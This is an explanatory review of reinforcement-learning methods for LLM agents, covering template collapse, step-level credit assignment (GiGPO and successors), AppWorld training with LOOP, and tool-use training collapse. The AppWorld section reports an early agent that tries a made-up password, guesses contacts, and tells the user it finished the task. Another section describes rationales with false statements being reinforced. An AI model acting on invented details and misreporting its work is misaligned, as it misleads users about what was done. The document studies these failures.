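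An agent can still play well when its rationale is generic. The model generates its action from both the prompt and the rationale, so the action can depend on the puzzle even when the rationale doesn't. In the first RAGEN study, Sokoban agents did about equally well with and without rationales. In such cases, template collapse is mainly a problem for people who read the rationale to find out what the agent is responding to.

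### Does the KL penalty cause it?

The KL penalty is the weakest part of the proposed explanation. It doesn't depend on the reward, but it doesn't pull every situation toward the same text either, because the reference model's rationales vary with the situation. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty keeps the mix of rationales that came before each action in a given situation before training. If the original model described each puzzle differently, that policy would too.

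*RAGEN-2* itself contains evidence for this. An appendix proves that if a policy stays close to the reference model in every situation, its mutual information also stays close to the reference model's. In the paper's plots, the measures fall sharply in the run without intervention but stay stable in runs with KL or entropy regularization. Strengthening these terms did little to raise the measure further, but that does not show that they cause it to fall.

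In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They trained small Transformers on symbol sequences generated by an artificial process with two hidden parts. The reward depended on only one part, so several answers earned the same reward, and the model's original choice among them depended on the other part. With a KL penalty of ordinary strength, the trained models kept their original preferences. With no penalty, they settled on one answer for each rewarded class, regardless of the earlier symbols. This happened even with exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor a regularization term caused it.

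The models usually still held the information they had stopped using, and a simple classifier could recover most of it from their internal signals. For GRPO, the switch happened at a KL weight between 0.003 and 0.02. Many current training recipes use no KL penalty.

The same thing could happen to rationales. Two rationales that lead to the same push in Sokoban earn the same reward, and training favors whichever one the model already writes more often. A template that fits every puzzle may also be reinforced by successes in all of them, while "the box is left of the target" is reinforced by successes in only some. This extrapolates from single-token answers, and nobody has tested it on agents that write full rationales. If it holds, rationales can become generic without the KL penalty being the cause, and removing the penalty could make them more generic.

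*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) adds a KL penalty, but no entropy bonus, to keep the agent's behavior from narrowing when it trains repeatedly on a small pool of tasks.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, seem to contradict this, but both results can be right. They trained models on single-answer reasoning problems and found that accuracy eventually collapsed with or without a KL penalty. They theorize that training concentrates on one solution strategy, and that a fixed penalty can't prevent this when the best strategy's reward is far enough above the next best. Li and colleagues' result concerns answers with *equal* rewards. Huang and colleagues also study the loss of different ways to solve one problem, whereas in template collapse the reasoning stops differing between problems.

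### Other failures and the lack of replication

Other collapses in agent training may be unrelated to templates. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traced sudden drops in reward to the special tokens that mark tool calls. Fragments of these tokens began to appear in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning stabilized a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, but a 1.7B Qwen3 model sometimes still collapsed. Zhao and colleagues describe another explanation, in which successful and failed searches share so many actions that penalizing the failures also suppresses correct behavior.

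No independent group appears to have replicated the *RAGEN-2* results. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents the same test and explanation, but it is by the same researchers, Wang, Gui and colleagues. Most of their experiments also use Qwen models, which may have affected the results. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* reports that the loss of reasoning persisted in Qwen2.5 across several training algorithms, while Mistral-7B consistently benefited from reasoning on the same tasks.

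## Household and shopping tasks in text: giving credit to single steps

The RAGEN agents had at most five replies to solve a Sokoban puzzle. In the text version of ALFWorld, an agent may take 50 steps on a household chore and usually gets no reward until the end, so it is especially hard to tell which steps deserve credit.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, print a trained Qwen2.5-7B model's complete attempt to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent writes that eggs are usually kept in the fridge, goes there and opens it, but finds none. It tries countertop 1, which has no eggs, and then countertop 2, which has three. It takes one, goes to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, returns to countertop 1 and puts the egg down. At each of the ten steps, the prompt contains the task, the last two observations and actions,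 the current observation and a list of permitted actions, but not the agent's earlier rationales.

WebShop has over 1.1 million products and a limit of 15 steps. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a blue men's tuxedo shirt in size XX-large for under $40. It searches, opens product pages, selects options and clicks "buy now". *Reward-Driven LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) explains that the shop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how closely the product's attributes match the request, and that only a full match counts as a success. Feng and colleagues gave 10 points for a success and nothing otherwise, even for a nearly correct purchase.

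Researchers still use both tasks, with the same step limits, in papers as recent as *Depth Before Breadth* (2026).

### What GRPO rewards in a long attempt

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the egg task and two succeed. One success is the attempt above with ten extra steps, in which the agent goes to five drawers and opens each one, finding nothing. The mean return is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so GRPO gives every token in this 20-step attempt an advantage of +1.73. Opening the fifth empty drawer gets as much credit as going to countertop 2, where the eggs are. In the six failures, every step gets −0.58, even if the agent found an egg and then ran out of time.

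Averaging over many attempts would correct these errors, but the agent in this study made only eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update.

### Comparing choices made in the same place

Trying several actions at every step would take too much computation, but Feng and colleagues noticed that attempts at the same task often pass through the same states, especially when an agent keeps returning to earlier ones. Their method, GiGPO, groups all the steps taken from the same state and compares what happened after each one.

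For each step, it computes the discounted return $R_t$ from that point on, with $\gamma=0.95$. The step-level advantage compares this with the other steps in the same state, and GiGPO adds it to the advantage of the whole attempt:

$$A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R\text{ in the same state})}{F},\qquad A_t=A^E+\omega A^S_t$$

Here $A^E$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $\omega$ is 1, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or simply 1.

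Suppose an agent reaches countertop 1 without an egg in each of two attempts. In attempt 1, it goes to a cabinet, opens it, finds nothing and returns to countertop 1. It then goes to countertop 2 and finishes the task six steps later. In attempt 2, it goes from countertop 1 to a drawer and never finds an egg. The table uses the standard deviation for $F$.

| Choice at countertop 1 | Return from there | GRPO | Step-level | GiGPO total |
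|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, first visit: cabinet | 6.30 | +1 | +0.54 | +1.54 |
| Attempt 1, second visit: countertop 2 | 7.35 | +1 | +0.86 | +1.86 |
| Attempt 2: drawer | 0 | −1 | −1.40 | −2.40 |

The decisive step now gets more credit than the detour, but the detour still gets substantial credit because it compares well with the choice that ended in failure. Suppose the agent had also gone straight to countertop 2 in attempt 2 and finished in six more steps. Both attempts would have succeeded, so GRPO would give every step an advantage of zero, while GiGPO would give −1.41 to the detour and +0.71 to each of the direct choices.

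The two visits in attempt 1 get different credit only because of the discount. With $\gamma=1$, both would have a return of 10 and equal credit. So within a successful attempt, GiGPO gives more credit to choices made closer to the end. This is reasonable when the agent has returned to where it started and gained nothing.

The comparison is less reliable when two states only look the same. *GAGPO* (2026), a later variant, describes the matching as an exact comparison of text. In the printed attempt, the agent gets exactly the same observation at countertop 1 at step 4, when it has no egg, and at step 10, when it is holding a hot one. If the program compares only the observation, it will put these steps in one group. Step 4 will then look worse than step 10, even though going to countertop 2 was the right choice at step 4.

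### GiGPO's results

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 150 updates. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. The GiGPO figures are for the version that divides by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
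| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |

Leaving out the division changed ALFWorld success by less than a point and raised WebShop success to 67.4% and 75.2%. GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is much larger than the variation between runs. PPO's critic also gives each step its own credit, but PPO beat GRPO only with the larger model, so finer credit helps only if the credit estimates are good.

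In a further test on the smaller model, removing either advantage lowered success. Without the step-level part, the losses were greatest in WebShop and in the harder chores, such as cooling an object or moving two. The extra calculation takes about half a second in an update of 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper says less than 0.002%, apparently a fraction printed as a percentage.)

These results come from agents allowed the full 50 or 15 steps, while *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the step limit.

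### When exact states rarely recur

A step with no match has nothing to be compared with. Its step-level advantage is zero, and it gets only the GRPO credit.

Papers disagree about how common single-member groups are in ALFWorld. Feng and colleagues report that they made up less than 35% of groups throughout training. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) puts 30% to 36% of *steps* in such groups, while *GAGPO* reports only 7.0% and 4.7% at two points in a GiGPO run. Single-member groups make up a larger share of groups than of steps, which may explain part of the disagreement.

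Steps are harder to match in search tasks, because two agents seldom retrieve the same documents. *KnowGPO* (2026) found that even when closely similar results counted as a match, 79.4% of groups contained only one step, and these groups held 48.2% of all steps. *KnowGPO* instead matches steps by what the agent has learned so far. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* drops the groups and compares each step with all the others, weighted by their similarity to it. Looser matching gives more comparisons, but some will be between situations that call for different actions. *AdaStep* (2026) therefore reduces the weight of the step-level advantage in states where differences in return seem to have little to do with the action.

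### Three alternatives from 2026

*T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates advantages as GiGPO does but changes which steps the agent trains on. It tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token. When this stops changing during a rationale, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model name an action. When a reply's average uncertainty is almost the same as at the previous step, the program discards the reply and has the model write another. With Qwen3-4B, success was 81.6% on WebShop and 90.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.8% and 80.5% for GiGPO, and attempts took about 25% fewer steps. The two parts seem to help only when used together. On WebShop, success was 63.7% without the resampling and 73.3% without the early stop, both below GiGPO. A fixed limit on reasoning length came close to the full method, at 79.2%.

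In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful outcome and compute how likely it would then be to take each of its earlier actions. Actions that look more likely in hindsight get more credit. The method needs no matching states. With Qwen2.5-7B, success was 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, far above GRPO but within a point or so of GiGPO. The WebShop comparison omits the better version of GiGPO, which had reached 75.2%. WebShop attempts took about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and the extra calculation took 8.3% of the training time.

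The original theory divides the hindsight probability of an action by the probability of the same action without hindsight. Tan and colleagues divide by the average hindsight probability over the attempt, which can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose opening the microwave has a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight, and going to countertop 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.3 with hindsight. The original ratios are 1 and 3, so going to countertop 2 gets more credit. If the average is 0.7, Tan and colleagues' ratios are 1.29 and 0.43, so opening the microwave gets more credit, even though it is a routine step. Their method limits the harm by ignoring negative hindsight credit in successful attempts.

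*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress in search tasks, where the trainer knows the correct answer. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of that answer given everything found so far. If $d_k$ is the remaining gap after $k$ steps (the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant), the next step gets a reward of $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a reward of 0.69, but going from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra steps alone can't raise it. The full method also passes some credit back to earlier steps, because a search may only help once the agent opens one of the results.

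On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the results were as follows.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, which fits the shortage of matching states, though each figure comes from a single run. TRACE needs a short, known answer to predict. The TRACE paper doesn't test the method on ALFWorld or WebShop, where the goal is a heated egg or a completed purchase and there is no such answer.

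### Rewards along the way

All these methods have to work out each step's share of a late reward, but some environments can reward partial progress instead. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure game with quests in several rooms. Their prompt asks for an action but not a rationale. They compared PPO with RLOO, which has no critic and measures each attempt against the average of the others. The untrained 7B model succeeded 29% of the time.

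| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

More frequent rewards helped RLOO at both settings. With PPO, the middle setting left the agent no better than before training. The paper reports only one result for each combination of algorithm and reward frequency, so the PPO drop may be due to chance, but designers who add step rewards should at least test them with the algorithm they plan to use.

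Reward quality also matters. In software repair tasks, GRPO reached 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed, compared with 4.2% when only passing every test earned a reward and 4% before training. Rewards based on tests written by two other models gave 7.2% and 9.3%. These figures come from only 25 test tasks, and according to the paper, performance on them is measured by the share of tests passed, which is also what the best reward trained.

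The choice of algorithm can matter more than the frequency of rewards. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments on simple TextWorld quests, PPO raised a 1.5B model's score from 15% to 88%, while GRPO reached only 18%. GRPO had done much better than PPO in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments with a model of the same size. The TextWorld agents had to compose commands without a list of permitted actions, which is one of several differences that could explain the reversal.

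### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained a 1.5B model on a fixed budget of 1,000 units. Each demonstration used 10 units, and each attempt during reinforcement learning used 1. They trained the model on quests with two rooms and four-step solutions, then also tested it on quests with four rooms and eight-step solutions.

| Demonstrations | Attempts with PPO | Success, same kind of quest | Success, harder quests |
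|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

The researchers recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, and argue that reinforcement learning is essential for harder quests. The table gives that claim little support. Demonstrations alone did 10 points better than this combination on familiar quests and only 4 points worse on harder ones. The drop to 35% with 80 demonstrations also suggests the figures for harder quests are noisy. Reinforcement learning alone did worst on harder quests, where even 5,000 attempts raised success to only 12%.

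A few demonstrations greatly reduce the number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. On familiar quests, training with 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts came within 3 points of training with 5,000 attempts. The best mix of demonstrations and attempts depends on how hard demonstrations are to get, and in TextWorld they take almost no effort because the game supplies its own solutions. The demonstrations must also come from the right task. Training on TextWorld collapsed when it started from a model fine-tuned on ALFWorld.

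### What this does for the rationale

Step-level credit is assigned to individual replies, but every token in a reply still gets the same advantage. At step 8 of the egg task, the agent stands at the open microwave with the egg in its hand. In its rationale, it says the egg is on countertop 2, although the prompt still contains the observation that it picked the egg up. It then gives the right command, to heat the egg. GiGPO compares this reply with others written at the open microwave, and since heating the egg is the best choice there, it reinforces the false statement more precisely than GRPO would. The false statement can't lose credit by causing a later mistake, because the next prompt leaves the rationale out.

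The shopping agent in the same paper opens the page for a T-shirt with a 3D graphic print because the description "suggests it might be a tuxedo shirt". At the next step, it writes that the product doesn't match the request, but it still chooses the color and size and buys the shirt.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, reward the reasoning more directly. Their agent tags its reasoning with activities such as planning, exploring and reflecting, and a program gives extra reward when the tagged behavior meets certain rules. They report 83.6% success for a 7B model on the hardest set of unseen tasks. *RLVMR* argues that rewarding only final success often reinforces flawed reasoning, and the egg example supports this. But meeting the rules doesn't show that the reasoning text is true. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language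 Agents* argues that most rewards of this kind favor steps that look like reflection or checking, without estimating whether those steps contributed to success.

*RLAnything* (2026) comes closer to checking the text itself. On ALFWorld, it trains a second model to judge each step and instructs it to consider whether the reasoning is relevant and free of contradictions and hallucinated content. A judge that was also given the earlier steps could catch the misplaced egg.

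## Tasks in everyday apps: what changes in a tool-using agent

In ALFWorld, the agent picks from a list of permitted actions, but an agent that runs errands on someone's phone has to write its own commands, and a mistake may send money to the wrong person. In *AppWorld*, Trivedi, Khot and colleagues built a simulation for testing such agents, with nine apps that include email, payments, music, shopping and a phone. The agent operates them by writing Python code, which can call any of the apps' 457 functions. At each step it writes a rationale and some code, then sees what the code printed. At the end, automatic tests check whether the agent made the requested changes and no others.

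Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a model in AppWorld and measured how its behavior changed. One task asks the agent to like all of today's transactions on Venmo, a payment app, that involve the user's roommates. The agent has to identify the roommates from the contacts in the phone app, because Venmo only lists friends.

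In one attempt from early in training, the agent planned to identify the roommates by "assuming roommates are friends in Venmo", and liked two transactions. In another, it first tried to log in with the password "dummy_venmo_pass". Later it couldn't search the phone contacts because it hadn't logged in to the phone app. Instead of logging in, it wrote down four email addresses, treated them as the roommates' and liked the matching transactions. It then told the user it had liked all the relevant ones. The guess was partly lucky, since the first transaction it found was also on the trained agent's list.

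After 530 updates, the agent read the documentation for the contact search, logged in to the phone app and searched for contacts with the relationship "roommate". It opened Venmo only after that, then went through the feed page by page and liked four transactions.

### Leave-one-out PPO

The training method, called LOOP, runs each task $K$ times and compares each attempt's return with the average return of the other attempts:

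$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}R_i$$

An attempt's return is the share of the task's tests that it passed. If a task has ten tests and four attempts pass 10, 5, 5 and 4 of them, their returns are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Return | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.467 | +0.533 | +1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.633 | −0.133 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.633 | −0.133 | −0.43 |
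| 0.4 | 0.667 | −0.267 | −0.85 |

Leaving out an attempt's own return keeps the baseline independent of that attempt. The result is the same as subtracting the mean of all four returns, 0.6, and multiplying by 4/3. The more important difference from GRPO is that LOOP, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

LOOP then makes several PPO updates from each batch, with a separate clipped ratio for each token. It needs no critic and keeps only one copy of the model in memory. With a single update per batch, the clipping has no effect and LOOP becomes RLOO, the simpler method that Wang and Ammanabrolu used in TextWorld. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its AppWorld agents with one update per batch because reusing batches required more computing power than was available.

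Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 tasks, three variants of each of 24 scenarios. The model made six attempts at each task, with up to 40 steps per attempt. The best run took 42 hours on 16 GPUs.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The normal test set has 168 tasks. The challenge set has 417 harder ones, some of which use apps that never appeared in training.

| Agent | Normal | Challenge |
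|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI o1, prompted | 61.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the benchmark's solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, repeatedly fine-tuned on its own successes | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, PPO with a critic | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen, LOOP with division by the standard deviation | 61.9% | 39.8% |
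| Qwen, LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

The reinforcement learning figures come from each method's best training run. Over three runs, LOOP averaged 66.4% and 41.7%, which cuts its lead over o1 on the normal tasks from 9 points to 4.5.

Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions made the model much worse. Whoever wrote them already knew what was in the apps. In one task, the agent has to read a text message to find out which movie recommendations to send, but the solution can skip that step because its author knew what the message said. A model that copies such code learns to act on information it doesn't have. UCB's choices were better training data in the button game because they were based on the same log that the agent saw.

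After training on only 72 tasks, the agent still varied its approach to the roommate task. In 100 attempts, it succeeded 98 times and used four distinct strategies, such as starting from the phone contacts or from the Venmo feed. Training on so few tasks might have been expected to produce one fixed routine, like the repeated phrases in the RAGEN study.

AppWorld scores have risen a good deal since then. In February 2026, the Qwen3-14B agent from *Explore More, Drift Less* topped the public leaderboard with 86.9% on normal tasks and 67.6% on challenge tasks, up from averages of 32.4% and 19.7% before training. Prompted agents have improved too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 83.9% on the normal tasks with a plain ReAct prompt, and 89.3% with a system that selects written skills for each task. A system built on Sonnet 4.6 scored about 98% on both sets, but under different rules that allowed it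 to debug its work during the test.

*Explore More, Drift Less* also reports results that conflict with two of Chen and colleagues' choices. Chen and colleagues left out the hardest training tasks because including them didn't help and even hurt performance, but the newer agent scored 6.0 points lower without them. The newer agent also scored 17.4 points lower with two updates per batch than with one, although Chen and colleagues had made several. Each of these comparisons rests on one run per setting.

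The newer paper attributes the first disagreement to the number of attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.05$, that probability is 26% with Chen and colleagues' six attempts and 81% with the newer paper's 32. But the formula assumes that only complete success earns a reward. Chen and colleagues gave partial credit, so attempts that all failed could still have different returns, and the number of attempts can only be part of the explanation.

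### Five changes in behavior

Chen and colleagues ran the untrained and trained models three times on each of 57 development tasks to see what the agent had learned. They had used these tasks to choose the best checkpoint but not to update the weights.

| Behavior | What the researchers counted | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching code | Share of steps with more than one block of code | 8.0% | 1.3% |
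| Reading documentation | Calls to the documentation function per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Giving up | Share of failed functions that the agent never called successfully afterwards | 23% | 7.6% |
| Writing "assume", "assumed" or "assuming" | Occurrences per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| Writing "dummy" | Occurrences per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |

The first three rows measure actions. The clearest result is that batching, or putting several code blocks in one reply, fell by a factor of six. When the agent batches, it writes the later blocks before seeing what the first one does, so one wrong password can spoil them all. Total code per attempt fell only from 3,132 characters to 2,835, so the agent was doing about as much work in smaller pieces.

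After training, the agent consulted the documentation about 60% more often per attempt. Longer attempts could raise this number even if the agent were no more careful at each step, and the paper doesn't report the average number of steps. In the printed attempts, however, the trained agent looks up most functions before first using them, which suggests a real change.

The threefold drop in giving up is harder to interpret. When a step ends in an error, every app function in that step counts as failed until the agent uses it again in a step without errors. An agent that sensibly switches to another function therefore counts as having given up on the first. One error in a large batch can also mark several functions as failed, so the drop in batching alone may have changed this number. The trained agent had errors at 8.2% of steps, compared with 23% for the untrained one, and the errors were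 probably different. A fair test of persistence would start both models from the same failed call.

The two word counts cover the whole reply, including the code. "Dummy" often appears in an action, as when the agent sends "dummy_venmo_pass" to the login function, while "assuming" appears more often in the rationale. After training, both words were rare, appearing about four and five times in 171 attempts.

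### Whether fewer "assuming" words mean fewer assumptions

In the roommate task, the word and the behavior changed together. Chen and colleagues summarize three attempts from early in training and three from late in training. The agent guessed who the roommates were in all the early attempts and looked them up in all the late ones.

The 30-fold drop in "assuming" and related words applies only to the development tasks. On the 72 training tasks, the count fell from 1.94 per attempt to 1.54, about a fifth. The agent still acted more carefully on those tasks, as documentation lookups doubled and the rate of giving up fell from 29% to 4.1%. A few attempts that repeat these words many times may be keeping the average high, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

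The trained agent also makes assumptions without stating them, and a word count would not detect the resulting mistakes. Asked to repay someone called Kristin, the agent searched the text messages with "Kristin" entered as the phone number. It looked up her number only after the app returned an error. In another task, the user wanted to download the liked songs in their Spotify library. The agent failed because it downloaded all liked songs, including some that weren't in the library.

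Training may have discouraged plans that begin with an assumption. Or the agent may still make the same assumptions without writing the word, in which case a person reading the rationale would lose a useful warning. The roommate attempts are good evidence that at least some of the assumptions disappeared. A better measure would check whether each name, password and address that the agent passes to an app appeared earlier in the context.

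AppWorld also can't test whether an agent knows when to ask the user a question, because its tasks never require one. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) altered the tasks so that the agent had to ask for missing details, report that something was impossible or get approval. For example, a user who has bought several shirts may ask to return one without saying which. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when it received the missing information in advance. Even models much newer than Chen and colleagues' therefore fail many tasks because they don't get the information they need from the user.

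### Collapse in tool-use training and extra supervision

Chen and colleagues' training was stable when they clipped each token separately, but tool-use training often collapses. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* trained two small Qwen models on 300 questions that require several tool calls, and traced the collapse to the special tokens around those calls. By the end of a collapse, the models' replies contained only a marker that opens a tool call and another that ends the turn.

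A test on a second benchmark suggests that the collapsed 1.5B model could still choose tools. It scored 0% when it had to write calls in the format used in training, but 24.75% with a different format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. The damage was therefore largely limited to the training format, though reinforcement learning hadn't improved the model's score in the other format.

The researchers then tried several kinds of extra supervision. The table shows average success over four kinds of tool-use question.

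| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 16.75% | 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO with a correct solution added to each group | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO with hints during some attempts | 0% | 0.75% |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on failed questions | 20.0% | 23.25% |
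| The same, with written critiques of the attempts | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Only the last two methods, which keep the two kinds of update separate, improved both models while still using reinforcement learning. Adding correct solutions or hints to GRPO trains the model on text it would have been unlikely to write in that situation, and the model then moved away from its starting point much faster.

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, since supervised fine-tuning alone got within about 3 points of the alternating method. The two successful methods also made the 1.5B model depend on the training format. On the second benchmark, which uses an unfamiliar format, the models trained with them scored 8.75% and 12.0%, well below the untrained model.

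These results concern the form of tool calls more than the reasoning. The Qwen3 model ran with its reasoning switched off. The paper attributes the model's collapse after fine-tuning to a mismatch between the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which contained an empty reasoning section, and the demonstrations, which did not.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, a run without a KL penalty learned normally for about 70 updates, then its entropy collapsed and its success stalled. By contrast, *AIR* (2026), which trains models to run code in the middle of their reasoning, reports that when nearly every reply used code, entropy kept rising until training failed. A monitor that checks only for falling entropy would miss this failure.

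### What current agent training rewards

Reinforcement learning on rationales and tool calls together has become common. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes training on verified outcomes as a core technique for agents that work over many steps. Several 2026 reports disclose what earns a reward.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on AppWorld with the same partial credit as Chen and colleagues. *Explore More, Drift Less* rewards only complete success, and switching it to partial credit lowered its score by just 1.8 points. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, combines a reward for complete success with a score for partial progress. Only failed attempts get the progress score, because successful ones already meet all its criteria. For questions that need web searches, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) has another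 model judge the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

The reports also differ in how they treat attempts that never finish. Chen and colleagues count an attempt that runs out of steps as a failure. *Search More, Think Less* removes some of these attempts from training, along with those that failed because of a server error, to keep training stable. *Explore More, Drift Less* removes an attempt only when the server was at fault and gives 0 to an agent that gets stuck in a loop. Removing unfinished attempts avoids penalizing the agent for a broken website, but it also lets an agent search aimlessly until its steps run out without any penalty.

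## Trained and untrained models compared at the same step

The behavior counts from AppWorld compare whole attempts, and after a few steps a trained agent and an untrained one are usually in different situations. This makes it hard to tell whether the trained agent chooses better or has only reached a situation where good choices are easier. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues removed this difference by giving both models the same history and comparing what they did next.

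The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO. The step-by-step comparison uses the 4B model on two tasks. One is Frozen Lake, this time without slippery ice. The other is DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent submits a program, sees the test results and can revise the program, for up to ten submissions in total. Their other tasks have no reliable way to score a single action.

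### The matched-state test

Zhu and colleagues collected states from partway through attempts, half from the trained model's attempts and half from the untrained model's. At each state, they sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average scores. In programming, the score is the share of tests that the submitted program passes. In Frozen Lake, the score is the exact value of the move, which an algorithm computes assuming perfect play afterwards and a discount of 0.95 per step.

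They then repeated the test just after an injected error. In Frozen Lake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it left the player farther from the goal. In programming, they had a smaller model alter the agent's program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | Frozen Lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
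| Error states where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Untrained model's success when continuing from error states | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's success when continuing from error states | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model completes more tasks than the untrained model, even though its actions at ordinary states were slightly worse on average.

The scoring may explain part of this. In Frozen Lake, a step in the wrong direction typically adds two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, which lowers the value by about 10% (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Falling into a hole lowers it to 0. The training reward depends only on reaching the goal within 70 steps, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid holes but very little reason to avoid detours. A count of states gives both mistakes the same weight. In programming, a rough draft scores badly even if its failed tests show the agent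 what to fix. The trained model may therefore have come to waste more steps without getting worse at what it was rewarded for.

On a fixed set of 512 programming states, the model's step score fell gradually during training, by 0.097 in total, while its reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331.

### Recovering from errors

The injected errors were not the agent's own, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as proxies. They also ran a small test with real errors on BFCL, a benchmark in which the agent calls software functions. Both models continued from the same 191 failed calls, about half of them made by each model. The trained model corrected 79 of the calls (41.4%) in its next action, while the untrained model corrected 52 (27.2%). The trained model's advantage therefore isn't limited to artificial errors.

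The trained model's advantage over the untrained one was also larger later in an attempt. This may be the same effect. Attempts that go smoothly end early, so late states come disproportionately from attempts in which something has gone wrong.

The Frozen Lake result is odd because a trained model that is no better than the untrained one on other squares shouldn't be much better after a wrong move. A wrong move still leaves the player on an ordinary square, where the best next move depends on the map and the steps left, not on how the player got there. The injected errors may lead to harder parts of the map, or the untrained model may choose worse when its prompt contains a bad move.

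Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found an effect of this kind in a very simple task. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers filled the history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened with larger models too.

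Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern the context contains, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the program removes earlier reasoning from the history. Cutting the history also helped models without a reasoning mode, so training may not explain the whole effect.

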